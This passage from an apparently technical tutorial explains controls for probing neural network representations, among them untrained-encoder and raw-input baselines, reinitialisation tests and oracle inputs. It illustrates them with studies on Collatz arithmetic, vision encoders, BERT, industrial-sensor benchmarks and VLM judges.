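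Even a correct comparison with shuffled labels doesn't identify what the probe has found, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every property of the input. Among the rewritten exam answers, the correct ones tended to be longer, and a classifier that used only word count had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.77, depending on the style. When Mishra and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the exam's original answers, where word count gave only 0.52, the average AUROC was 0.653, so the probes had found something besides length. But this is well below the 0.775 for the rewritten answers, so length may have contributed to that higher score, although the original wording may also have been harder to judge. A more specific control would shuffle the labels only among answers of the same length. This would preserve the relation between labels and length, so the shuffled score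 would show how much a probe could achieve from length alone.

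## Untrained encoders and raw inputs as baselines

A probe can read a property from a trained encoder even if training contributed nothing, because the property may already have been easy to read from the input. Random labels cannot reveal this, since they are unrelated to the input. Experimenters therefore train the same kind of probe on the raw input and on an untrained encoder, which has the same architecture but random weights. If the probe does as well on either of these as on the trained encoder, its success is not evidence that the encoder learned the property during training.

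The network may still have had the information when its trained encoder scores no better than the baselines. Suppose linear probes name the shapes of coloured objects with 95% accuracy from the trained encoder, the untrained encoder and the pixels. Training has not made shape easier to read, but a linear probe can still read it from the representation that the later layers receive. If the network answers by colour, lost shape information is unlikely to be the reason. A trained encoder that scores below the untrained one is more worrying, because training has made shape harder to read. Hermann and Lampinen saw this in two layers of their classifier.

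### Why random weights keep information

Random weights usually mix the parts of an input without mapping different inputs to the same output. A linear layer with as many outputs as inputs multiplies the input by a square matrix, and a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers is invertible with probability 1, so the input can be recovered from the output and the weights. The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, loses information in any single unit, but a layer with enough units normally still gives different outputs for different inputs. The main exceptions are layers much narrower than their input and layers that average over many positions.

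Random weights can even make information easier to read. In the earlier example with the digits u, v and w, a linear classifier could not tell whether v and w differed. Suppose we pass v and w through two hidden units whose weights happen to be these:

h₁ = max(0, 0.8v − 0.5w)

h₂ = max(0, 0.9w − 0.6v)

| v | w | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | Do v and w differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
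| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | no |

The sum exceeds 0.7 exactly when the digits differ, so a linear classifier can now solve the task using untrained hidden units. Many other pairs of random units would fail, but a wide layer is likely to contain some that work.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, derive a general version from the theory of random features. They assume that each variable of interest can be written as a weighted average over all possible random features, with a mean squared weight of at most R², and that no feature exceeds K in size. For k variables, a linear probe with a total mean squared error of at most ε then exists with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of random features is at least

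d = kK²R² / (εδ)

The proof treats the d features in the network as a random sample from the full average, so the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d. With k = 2, K = 1, R² = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 4,000 features. This bound is cautious, and far fewer may be enough. In Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation with two variables, a probe on an untrained network was almost perfect once the network had about 100 features.

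Real encoders may still be too narrow for the theorem to help, so researchers have to measure the untrained encoder's score. Kutluozen and colleagues tested DINOv3, a vision transformer that describes each picture with 768 numbers, on drawings of four people and two animals. The probes predicted the figures' positions with an R² of 0.91 for the trained encoder and 0.66 for the untrained one, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

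### Making the comparison fair

The experimenter should draw the untrained encoder's weights from the same distribution used to initialise the trained one. They should also read both encoders at the same layer, on the same cases, and repeat the comparison with several sets of random weights.

The probe's settings need tuning separately for each encoder. Kutluozen and colleagues used ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. The features of their untrained encoders had 14 to 29 times less total variance than those of trained ones, so a probe needed larger weights to read the same variable from them. When they used one fixed penalty, DINOv3 scored 0.88 with training and 0.33 without. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the scores were 0.91 and 0.66, so more than half of the apparent benefit of training had come from the choice of penalty.

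Some architectures also contain normalisation layers, which store averages from the training data. In an untrained network, these averages are still at their starting values. Kutluozen and colleagues left them that way in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, because calculating them from the evaluation pictures would have let the control learn from data. They excluded ResNet-50 from their counts of how many encoders beat their controls.

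For the raw-input baseline, the experimenter trains the probe directly on pixels, digits or sensor readings. The table gives R² values for probes on both baselines and on trained DINOv3. It covers the drawings of people and animals that Kutluozen and colleagues call SVG-World, and three standard collections that show single objects against plain backgrounds.

| Pictures | Raw pixels | Untrained DINOv3 | Trained DINOv3 |
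|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World | 0.995 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| dSprites | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| MPI3D-realistic | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Trained DINOv3 beats both baselines only on MPI3D-realistic. On SVG-World, a linear probe can recover positions almost perfectly from the raw pixels, probably because each figure moves within its own fixed lane. Random weights make the positions harder to recover, and training avoids most of this loss, so DINOv3's lead over the untrained encoder does not show that it learned to work out positions. The pixel probe did have larger inputs, with 3,072 numbers per picture compared with 768 for the probes on DINOv3.

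### Reading digits in the Collatz task

Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, used both baselines on a task whose exact solution is known. A transformer reads the digits of a whole number n in a chosen base and outputs the digits of the next number in its Collatz sequence:

T(n) = n/2 if n is even, and 3n + 1 if n is odd

This is a single step, unlike the long jumps that Charton and Narayanan studied. The transformer's encoder reads the input digits, and its decoder writes the output digits. An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right.

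Researchers might take it as a sign of mathematical understanding if they could read the remainder of n after division by 8 or 16 from the encoder. In base 8, however, the remainder after division by 8 is simply the last digit. If d₀ is the last digit and d₁ the one before it, then

n mod 16 = d₀ + 8 × (d₁ mod 2)

A linear classifier can calculate this from the digits without an encoder. The leading digit of T(n) is harder because it depends on both ends of the number. The last digit determines whether n is halved or roughly tripled, and the first digits determine how that changes the leading digit. A linear classifier on the input digits adds up a separate contribution from each digit, so it cannot make the effect of the first digits depend on the last one.

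Gomezjurado Gonzalez trained linear classifiers on the input digits, on the representations from an untrained encoder, and on those from an encoder at two stages of training. The full model containing the trained encoder began to generalise near step 44,000. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on new numbers.

| Representation | n mod 16 | Carry out of the last digit | Leading digit of T(n) |
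|---|---|---|---|
| Input digits, one-hot | 100% | 100% | 60.7% |
| Untrained encoder | 100% | 100% | 85.2% |
| Trained encoder, step 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 93.9% |
| Trained encoder, step 160,000 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |

The first two columns contain no evidence of learning. In the last column, the trained encoder scores 38.8 points higher than the input digits, but random weights account for 24.5 of those points and training added only the other 14.3. An experimenter who used only the raw-input baseline would have credited training with all 38.8.

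An untrained encoder does not always preserve these properties so well. Gomezjurado Gonzalez also probed Pythia-160M, a small language model, at the last position of the input. Before the model was trained, classifiers recovered the last digit perfectly but reached between 73% and 94% accuracy on n mod 16 and T(n) mod 8. After 1,000 steps of ordinary language training, they reached 100% on both. Training this model therefore improved the encoding of a property that a linear classifier can read from the raw digits.

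### A new decoder on a frozen encoder

Probe accuracy doesn't show how useful an encoder is to a network that has to learn the whole task. Gomezjurado Gonzalez tested that usefulness by training a new decoder on a frozen encoder, taken from a base-8 model that had trained for 500,000 steps on 1,000 numbers. For comparison, she trained decoders on a frozen untrained encoder and trained whole models from scratch. The test numbers excluded every number the trained encoder had seen.

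With 1,000 training numbers, the results were as follows:

| Encoder | Accuracy at step 2,000 | Accuracy at step 18,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, frozen | 94.7% | 96.1% |
| Untrained, frozen | 21.6% | 26.9% |
| Whole model trained from scratch | 30.7% | 37.3% |

The trained encoder made a very large difference. Freezing an encoder does not help by itself, since the decoder on the frozen untrained encoder did worse than the model trained from scratch.

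With 50,000 training numbers, the decoders reached about the same final accuracy on both frozen encoders. The decoder on the untrained encoder learned faster, passing 99% after 2,750 steps, compared with 5,000 to 6,000 on the trained encoder. This comparison slightly favours the untrained encoder because the larger training set included numbers with one more digit than the trained encoder had seen. The whole model trained from scratch was fastest, at 1,500 steps. All these runs used the same learning rate, and a different rate might have suited the untrained encoder better with 1,000 numbers.

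The decoder learned the task almost perfectly with 50,000 examples, so the untrained encoder must have kept the information the decoder needed. With 1,000 examples, the decoder could not learn to extract it. Probes with few labels show a similar difference. A few hundred labelled numbers were enough for a linear classifier to read the leading digit of T(n) from the trained encoder, but the classifier was less accurate on the untrained encoder at every number of labels tested. For n mod 8, both encoders required about the same number of labels.

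The trained encoder also kept becoming more useful after its own model had begun to generalise. In a test with a single run per checkpoint, new decoders trained for 1,000 steps reached 30.3% on the encoder from step 2,000, 59.6% on the one from step 50,000 and 93.5% on the one from step 500,000. The score at step 2,000 was low even though a linear classifier could read the leading digit from an encoder at that step with 93.9% accuracy, so a high probe score evidently does not guarantee that a decoder can learn the full answer quickly from few examples.

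### How the number base changes the cost of learning

The amount of data needed also depends on how the numbers are written. Gomezjurado Gonzalez trained whole models in six bases and measured how many distinct training numbers each needed to reach 90% accuracy on new numbers within 30,000 steps. All numbers were between 1 and 200,000. Models needed about 400 training numbers in base 6 and about 6,000 in base 8.

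She had predicted the difference from how carries work. To calculate 3n + 1 by hand, we work through the digits from right to left. At each digit d we add the incoming carry c to 3d, write the remainder after division by the base b, and pass on the carry ⌊(3d + c)/b⌋. The incoming carry is always 0, 1 or 2. In base 6, the digit 4 gives 12, 13 or 14, so the outgoing carry is 2 each time. In base 8, the digit 5 gives 15, 16 or 17, so the outgoing carry is 1 if the incoming carry is 0, and 2 otherwise. A change in the last digit can therefore travel along a series of digits whose outgoing carry depends on the incoming one, and alter the leading digit of the answer. This cannot happen in base 6, where each output digit depends only on the digit in the same position and the one to its right.

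Her carry measure quantifies this effect as the largest total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) between the distributions of outgoing carries for any two incoming carries, when all digits are equally frequent. In base 8, an incoming carry of 0 produces outgoing carries of 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 2/8. With an incoming carry of 2, the probabilities are 2/8, 3/8 and 3/8, so the distance between the two distributions is (1/8 + 0 + 1/8)/2 = 1/8. The measure is 0 for any base divisible by 3.

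| Base | Digits needed to write 200,000 | Carry measure | Training numbers needed, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 0 | 417 and 402 |
| 12 | 5 | 0 | 1,764 and 1,638 |
| 24 | 4 | 0 | 2,047 and 2,003 |
| 16 | 5 | 1/16 | 5,115 and 5,812 |
| 8 | 6 | 1/8 | 5,934 and 6,523 |
| 2 | 18 | 1/2 | 7,451 and 7,207 |

Numbers are longer in base 6 than in base 8, so shorter inputs don't explain the result. To rule out some other advantage of multiples of 3, Gomezjurado Gonzalez replaced 3n + 1 with 5n + 1. Bases divisible by 5 then became the easy ones. Base 10 needed fewer than 500 numbers, while the threshold for base 6 rose to about 10,000. The carry measure doesn't explain everything, because it is the same for bases 6, 12 and 24, yet their threshold rises with the number of different digits. She noticed this pattern afterwards and had not predicted it.

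These results are hard to classify as either missing information or the wrong inductive bias. With 2,000 training numbers, the model scored 99.9% on new numbers in base 6 and 49% in base 8, after fitting its training set in both. Every base identifies n exactly, so the input lacks no information in Shannon's sense. Training on 8,000 numbers raises base-8 accuracy to about 96%, which suggests that the model had too little data. But writing the original 2,000 numbers in base 6 also works, which suggests that the learner was poorly suited to base 8. Both repairs work because the number of examples needed depends on the learner, the encoding and the rule together. A useful verdict therefore has to include the amount of data, for example that this transformer does not learn the rule from 2,000 numbers in base 8 but does from 8,000.

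### A test against 100 reinitialised networks

An untrained encoder's score varies slightly with its random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with untrained encoders into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because they had not corrected for the large number of tests.

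The test works as follows. The experimenter reinitialises the network B times and repeats the full analysis on each copy. If m of these copies score at least as high as the trained network, then

p = (1 + m) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 copies it is just under 0.05.

The paper applies the test to three probing results. In the first, linear probes on the language model BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained model scored far above chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 reinitialised copies. The copies probably did well because an untrained BERT still gives each word its own random vector. The average of these vectors over a review depends mostly on which words the review contains, so a probe can learn that "terrible" indicates a negative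 review.

In the second result, on parts of speech, only the middle layers of trained BERT significantly outperformed the reinitialised copies, and their advantage was much smaller than over a baseline that always guesses the most frequent class. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, because a probe can recognise many words even from the output of random layers and memorise their parts of speech.

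The third result held up best. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the representations of their names in Pythia-160M. The copies kept the trained word embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above them. Probes on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the copies, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations because the copies' scores varied so little.

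Randomising all the weights, as in the BERT experiments, tests whether training added anything at all, whereas keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests only what the layers above them added. If Pythia's embeddings had also been random, the trained model's advantage would presumably have been larger, because much of its geographical information is already in the embeddings.

Failing this test does not prove that training added nothing. In the film reviews, the advantage over the reinitialised copies grew clearly towards the later layers, and a larger sample might have made it significant. The test also needs a correction if the experimenter examines several layers. With BERT's 12 layers, dividing the 5% threshold by 12 would require at least 239 reinitialised copies. The experimenter can instead compare the trained network's best layer with each copy's best layer, as with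 shuffled labels.

### When a probe does better than the model's own answers

*FactoryBench* (2026) shows how an untrained baseline can help when a model fails at a task that a probe can do. The benchmark tests language models on questions about sensor recordings from industrial robots. The recordings evidently contain much of the necessary information, because a human expert with software tools scored 96% and 98% on samples from the first two difficulty levels. The best model scored 71% and 66% on the same questions.

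To find out where Qwen3-4B fails, the researchers froze it and trained linear probes on its internal representations. One probe predicted whether a recording contained a fault, and another predicted which of six kinds of fault it was. They also asked the model both questions directly. As baselines, they trained probes on an untrained copy of the model and on summary statistics of the signals.

| Source of the answer | Is there a fault? | Which of six faults? |
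|---|---|---|
| Probe on trained model | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Probe on untrained model | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Probe on signal statistics | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Model's own answer | 0.37 | 0.13 |

Probes on an untrained network and on simple statistics are as accurate as the probe on the trained model. Without these two baselines, the first column would suggest that the model had learned to detect faults and merely failed to report them. The paper attributes the model's failure to read-out, which is reasonable in the sense that the information was available and the model did not use it. But the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model had computed whether a fault was present.

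The score of 0.37 also exaggerates the gap. Qwen3-4B reported a fault in every recording, and about 38% of the recordings contained one. A model that always reported no fault would have scored about 0.62, so 0.62 is a fairer floor for the probes than 0.5. The probes were also trained on labelled examples, while Qwen3-4B had no training on the task, so its failure is not strictly a generalisation failure.

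The linear probe predicted the kind of fault no better from the trained model than from the untrained one. The difference of 0.03 is well within the error for 61 test recordings, and both models averaged 0.45 over three random splits. The recordings must contain some information about the kind of fault, since the untrained model scored far above the chance level of 0.17.

The untrained model also did better than the signal statistics (0.52 compared with 0.30), possibly because the statistics include only the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and last value of each signal, which leaves out most of the order of events. A raw-input baseline that summarises the data this way can underestimate how much information the input contains.

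### Readable variables that take up little of the representation

Even if training clearly improves a probe's score, the probed variable may account for little of the representation's variance. Suppose a representation consists of 100 numbers with equal variance. Two are the variables we want to read, and the other 98 are unrelated to them. A linear probe can recover both variables perfectly, but they account for only 2% of the variance.

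Kutluozen and colleagues propose three diagnostics for such cases. All of them require the true values of the variables.

1. Reverse predictivity exchanges the probe's input and output. A linear model predicts the representation from the variables, and the score is the share of the representation's variance that it explains. In the example, the ordinary probe has an R² of 1 and the reverse one has an R² of 0.02.
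2. Spectral concentration looks only at the directions in which the representation varies most, taking as many of them as there are independent variables. It measures the average share of their variance that is a linear function of the variables.
3. The third diagnostic tests generalisation by training a probe under one condition and testing it under another, such as a different drawing style.

Reverse predictivity has a ceiling, because r variables can explain at most the variance in the r directions along which the representation varies most. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also report reverse predictivity as a fraction of this ceiling.

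In their simulation, a linear read-out recovered the two variables nearly perfectly from networks with 1,024 features, whether trained or not. Reverse predictivity was about 0.2 in the untrained network, 0.78 after training, and 0.99 after training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The penalty discourages a network from storing the variables in directions with little variance, because reading them from there requires large weights. The third diagnostic separated trained and untrained networks less well, since wide untrained networks also did well on values outside the probe's training range.

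The table below shows the results for real encoders, with the trained score first and the untrained score second. The last column is the correlation between predicted and true positions when the drawing style changes from an underwater scene to a western one or the reverse.

| Encoder | Ordinary probe, R² | Reverse predictivity | Spectral concentration | Correlation across styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
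| DINOv3-B/16 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.325 / 0.220 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

For DINOv3, training raised the ordinary probe's R² by less than 50% but increased reverse predictivity about eightfold. Even so, the positions took up only 31% of the share the ceiling allowed. Larger versions of DINOv3 had better ordinary probe scores but lower reverse predictivity, so a variable can be easier to read from a bigger encoder while taking up a smaller share of its representation. Results for the other two encoders show why one diagnostic is not enough, since training barely improved CLIP's transfer between styles, and untrained ResNet-50 transferred better than the trained version.

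A high score on these diagnostics is not evidence of learning either. On 3D Shapes, reverse predictivity was 0.11 for trained DINOv3, 0.67 for the untrained version and 0.84 for raw pixels. In such simple images, properties like position and colour account for most of the pixel variation, so an encoder whose output stays close to its input scores well without having learned anything. The comparison between trained and untrained encoders can also depend on how the variables are coded as numbers. Changing the coding changed which version had the higher reverse predictivity for two of the six combinations of transformer and standard image dataset.

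An experimenter could apply reverse predictivity to colour and shape separately, using all sixteen combinations. If a linear probe can decode both but colour explains 40% of the representation's variance and shape only 2%, the imbalance might help explain why the later layers came to rely on colour. That would fit the theory that networks come to rely on the most variable features early in training. It would still be only a correlation, because Kutluozen and colleagues measured representations and did not test whether a variable's share of the variance determines which rule a network learns.

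## Giving the network the information it may lack

A positive control for missing information is to train the same learner on an oracle input, which contains the true task variables, and check whether the failure disappears. The oracle input takes the place of a perfect representation, whereas training a new decoder on a frozen encoder, as in the Collatz experiments, tests one that a network has learned.

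If the failure disappears when the network is given the oracle input, the original input or encoder may not have supplied the information in a form the learner could use. If the failure remains, it must be at least partly due to the training data or the learner's inductive bias. Both conclusions depend on how the experimenter builds the oracle input.

### Choosing what to state and how

With the coloured shapes, the oracle input could have four units for colour and four for shape, with one unit active in each group. Suppose a linear classifier with starting weights close to zero learns the four training combinations by gradient descent. Red and circle always occur together in training, so their weights receive the same updates. For a red square, the red unit then supports "circle" as strongly as the square unit supports "square". Only the starting weights break the tie, so the classifier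 is right about half the time.

The scale of the codes can change this result. If the active colour unit has the value 2 instead of 1, its weights receive updates twice as large, and the classifier multiplies those weights by 2 when it computes each answer's score. Colour then contributes four times as much as shape to the score, so the classifier calls every red square a circle.

| Oracle input | Expected accuracy on the twelve held-out combinations |
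|---|---|
| Colour and shape, equal values | 50% |
| Colour and shape, colour values doubled | 0% |
| Colour and shape, shape values doubled | 100% |
| Shape only | 100% |

Each of the four inputs contains enough information to determine the answer. The network succeeds on the last one because that input leaves out colour, so its success doesn't show that the pictures lacked information about shape. An oracle input should therefore include the competing variables as well as the relevant one, all on the same scale.

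The experimenter can replace the raw input with the oracle input or give the network both. Replacing the raw input also removes any cues that the oracle input omits. If the network succeeds with the oracle input alone but fails with both, something in the raw input probably led it to learn the wrong rule. Because adding the oracle input makes the total input larger, a fair comparison is a network that receives each raw input with another case's oracle input, with the pairing reshuffled on every pass.

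What the control tests also depends on when the network receives the information. A network trained on pictures has no input units for explicitly stated variables, so the experimenter usually has to retrain it. Retraining tests whether the learner would find the rule if it had the information. A language model can receive the variables as text at test time, which tests whether the trained model can apply the rule.

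The main risk is that an oracle input makes the problem easier to compute as well as adding information. In the shapes example, the input contains the answer, so the network only has to copy part of it. The test is more informative when the answer requires a further step, such as deciding whether two objects have the same shape. The experimenter can also supply the variables in a complete but awkward form, such as the digits u, v and w in the earlier example. If a network succeeds with each shape's plain two-digit number but fails with u, v and w, the difference must come from how easy the information is to extract, because both inputs carry the same Shannon information.

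Even complete information may help one learner and not another. Schwarcz (2026), in *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space*, trained networks to infer a hidden variable from a series of noisy observations. Several hidden variables jointly determined the probability of each observation, and the networks received the exact parameters of these interactions as input. A fully trained recurrent network, which carries a memory from one observation to the next, became as accurate as an ideal Bayesian observer. An echo state network, whose recurrent weights stay random, levelled off at the accuracy of an observer that keeps separate beliefs about each variable and so ignores their interactions. With only one hidden variable, and so no interactions, the two networks did equally well. The echo state network's result alone could have suggested that the networks needed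 more information than the parameters provided.

### Coordinates that the network fails to combine

An oracle input did not prevent failure in a simple drawing task. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, trained networks to draw a blurred spot at a given position in a picture of N by N pixels. The networks received the horizontal coordinate x and the vertical coordinate y on separate input units. The training set left out a square block of positions in the middle or a corner of the picture. Every value of x and y still occurred in training, so the test positions were new combinations of familiar values.

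Liang and colleagues tried four encodings of the coordinates:

- a one-hot code for each coordinate;
- a small bump of activity centred on the coordinate's value;
- a positional encoding;
- a ramp code, with one unit per coordinate whose activity rises with the value.

The convolutional networks failed with all four, and fully connected ones gave similar results. Some networks could draw a spot just inside the block, where it overlapped spots from training. Further in, they drew several spots at once.

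The extra spots have a pattern. Let D(x, y) be the picture that the network draws, and let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of the coded x and y values in training. For a held-out position, Liang and colleagues found that

D(x, y) ≈ D(x, ȳ) + D(x̄, y)

The network thus adds together what it learned to draw for this x and what it learned to draw for this y. They describe the same behaviour with a measure of similarity between two positions i and j:

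K(i, j) = δ_x + δ_y − δ_x δ_y

Here δ_x is 1 if the positions have the same x and 0 otherwise, and δ_y is defined the same way for y. K is therefore 1 if the positions share x or y. The overlap between the network's pictures of held-out positions and its pictures of training positions resembled K. Drawing a single spot requires "and" instead of "or", because the spot belongs only where both coordinates match.

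Liang and colleagues also followed the coordinates through the network. For each layer, they calculated how its activity changes when x or y shifts slightly. If g_xx and g_yy are the squared sizes of these two changes and g_xy is their dot product, the layer's factorisation score is

1 − |g_xy| / (g_xx + g_yy)

The score is 1 if the two changes are perpendicular and 0.5 if they are identical. It fell gradually with depth, as did the accuracy of linear probes for x and y. The coordinates were perfectly separate at the input, but later layers mixed them.

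The two repairs that worked gave the network no more information about the requested position. One changed the learner so that it turned each coordinate value into its own picture-sized pattern and was penalised for complicated patterns. Without the penalties, this network had the lowest error on training positions and the highest on held-out ones.

The other repair added pictures of stripes to the training data. Each stripe picture was paired with one coordinate, with the other set to −1, which gave the network examples of what a single coordinate contributes. A network trained only on stripes drew two crossing stripes at held-out positions, although its training data contained no crossings. When the training also included some spots outside the block, the network drew proper spots inside the block. The number of training pictures needed for 90% accuracy grew roughly as the cube of the picture's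 width with spots alone, but only in proportion to the width with stripes.

Missing information in the input can't explain the original failure, because the coordinates fully specified each picture. The first repair also shows that the training data contained enough information for a learner with a different inductive bias to generalise. But not all networks that receive separate labels fail this way. The generators that Sethi and colleagues trained drew the right size for almost all held-out combinations of position and size. The results may differ because Liang and colleagues held out a solid block, so positions near its centre had no close neighbours in training.

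### Frames compared with stated facts

Stating the facts helped much more in a test of vision-language models as judges. In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models a successful run of a task, such as fetching a key and opening a door, in a simulated grid world. The models had to name the type of task, infer its exact objective, and judge whether a second run achieved it. The joint score counts a case as correct only if all three answers are right.

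The models received rendered frames, a list of observable facts about the runs, or both. The facts did not include the objective, the verdict, the reward or whether the run had ended. The table gives the results for 98 groups of runs in nine environments.

| Model | Evidence | Type of task | Objective | Verdict | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | frames | 0.442 | 0.405 | 0.731 | 0.320 |
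| GPT-5.4 | facts | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.895 | 0.820 |
| GPT-5.4 | both | 0.854 | 0.874 | 0.881 | 0.765 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | frames | 0.704 | 0.395 | 0.755 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | facts | 0.949 | 0.912 | 0.973 | 0.895 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | both | 0.983 | 0.929 | 0.997 | 0.929 |

Giving GPT-5.4 facts instead of frames cut its joint error rate from 68% to 18%. Its score for identifying the objective more than doubled, while its verdicts improved less. Much of its difficulty with frames was therefore in working out what the agent was supposed to do, before it reached the final judgement.

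The two models showed different weaknesses on matched pairs of runs, in which the agent performs the same actions but a change to the environment makes one run fail. Judging from frames, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted only 61.2% of the successful runs, but when it accepted one, it rejected the failed run in the pair 98.3% of the time. GPT-5.4 accepted 74.5% of the successful runs, but rejected the failed run in only 63.0% of those pairs. Stating the facts raised the share of pairs judged correctly on both runs from 60.2% to 92.9% for Gemini and from 46.9% to 76.5% for GPT-5.4.

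These results don't show whether the frames lacked the facts or the models failed to read them. Zhang and colleagues note that the conditions differ in the evidence available, not just in its layout. The list of facts also picks out observations that the model would otherwise have to find in a long series of frames. GPT-5.4's remaining errors do suggest that better information would not eliminate every error. Its gain is less certain across environments than across groups of runs, because the confidence interval calculated with environments as the units includes zero. Neither model was trained on this task, so the low scores from frames are not strictly generalisation failures.

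Changing the input can also change whether the scoring program can parse a model's answers. In another of the benchmark's tasks, the program could parse only 20.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's scene descriptions. After Zhang and colleagues corrected how the answers were generated and routed, it could parse 99.3%, and the share of descriptions that met a high accuracy threshold rose from 9.0% to 45.1%. An experimenter should therefore check what share of answers the program fails to parse in every condition.

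### A readable position and a missing action

An oracle test can be useful even when a probe score is good. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) reimplemented LeWorldModel, a network that learns to predict what it will observe after an action. In the test environment, TwoRoom, a point moves between two rooms through a door. An encoder turns each frame into 192 numbers, and a predictor uses these numbers and the action to predict the encoder's output for the frame five steps later.

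In Singh's first version, the prediction loss reached about 0.30 during the first pass through the training data and changed by less than 4% over the next nine passes. A linear probe recovered the point's position from the encoder's output with an R² of 0.9977. A second probe, given the encoder's output for two successive frames, recovered the sum of the actions between them with an R² of 0.929. Singh concludes that the predictor's inputs contained everything it needed, so the problem was in the predictor and its optimisation.

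The position probe supports the claim that the encoder was not the bottleneck. The action probe doesn't support the rest of the argument. Its success does not show that the predictor received the actions, because the probe had access to the later frame, which the predictor has to predict.

Singh reports later in the same paper that the data loader had passed on only one of the five actions between frames. The displacement over five steps depends on the sum of all five. If the actions were independent and equally variable, knowing one would leave four fifths of the variance in that sum unexplained. In the real data, the displacement implied by the single action was wrong by a median of 25.59 units, while the point typically moved 13.3 units.

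After Singh supplied all five actions and corrected the scaling of actions and pixels, the loss on held-out data fell from 0.3064 to 0.0086. Singh made these changes together and ran each version with only one random seed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the missing actions. But the predictor had clearly lacked information it needed. An oracle input containing only the position would not have fixed the failure, and would have seemed to confirm that the predictor was at fault. To rule out missing information, an experimenter has to supply everything the answer depends on, including inputs that don't pass through the encoder.

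Probes also need testing on the inputs that cause the failure. Singh first measured planning in a simplified 32-pixel copy of TwoRoom, where it did worse than random actions. The position probe kept an R² of about 0.99 because it was tested on frames from the original environment. Once encoded, the copy's frames were a median distance of 61.03 from the nearest real frame, compared with 2.43 between neighbouring real frames.

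The failure itself may be a measurement error. With the corrected data, the prediction loss was about 0.015 in training but 4.60 on held-out data, which looks like a severe generalisation failure. Singh then measured the loss on both sets of data in training mode, where a normalisation layer uses statistics from the current batch, and in evaluation mode, where it uses stored averages.

| Data | Loss in training mode | Loss in evaluation mode |
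|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.0149 | 4.5525 |
| Held-out | 0.0151 | 4.6034 |

The gap depended on the mode and hardly on the data. The stored averages were out of date, and recalculating them removed the gap without changing any weights.

Singh also used true positions to check whether a task was possible. A planner given these positions and a built-in route through the door reached the goal in all 110 episodes where it was in the same room and all 110 where it was in the other room. This rules out unreachable goals as an explanation for a network's failures. It doesn't show that a network could learn the task from positions, because the planner didn't have to learn the route.

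### Facts in the training data that the network does not use

Information can also be present in the training data without being usable at test time. The title of *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) comes from experiments in which rats explored a maze when they were not hungry or thirsty, and later went straight to the food or water when they needed it. The paper tests whether language models can also learn something that is of no use at the time and use it later.

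In one test, transformers were trained from scratch on many codebooks. Each codebook has a name and assigns an output symbol to each of 40 input symbols. Some training documents define a codebook, some use it to encode a message, and some do both. For certain codebooks, a few of the input-output pairs appear in definitions but never in an encoded message. At test time, the model must encode a message made up only of the input symbols from these pairs, given the codebook's name but not its definition.

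The models scored close to zero, and three other tests narrow down the reason. The models could recite the definition when prompted with the codebook's name, so they had stored the pairs. They could encode new messages with symbols that had appeared in encoded training messages, so they had learned the task. They could also encode the held-out symbols when the definition was in the context, the text a model receives with the question. The models therefore failed because they did not apply the stored facts to the new task.

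Lampinen and colleagues then trained models with oracle retrieval, which places a relevant training document in the context, usually with some irrelevant ones. These models did very well on the codebook test. Neither training on larger batches nor retrieving only irrelevant documents produced the same improvement, so extra text alone does not explain the benefit.

Putting the definition into the input repaired the failure, even though the model had already stored the definition in its weights. An oracle input may therefore succeed only because it puts information the network already has where the network can use it, so its success doesn't prove that the information was missing. The recall test distinguishes between these explanations. Without it, an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the training data had never taught the model the pairs.

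Retrieval also worked only if the model had learned to use its context. When the training documents contained no examples of using information from earlier in the same document, models with oracle retrieval scored only about 6% on the codebook test and about 12% on a similar test that required reversing relations such as "X contains Y". In mazes, oracle retrieval also helped agents find objects that had never been their goal in training, but they still succeeded far less often than with familiar goals. Reaching a new goal takes a long series of correct moves, so having the right memory in the context may not be enough.

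### Testing whether a network uses what a probe can read

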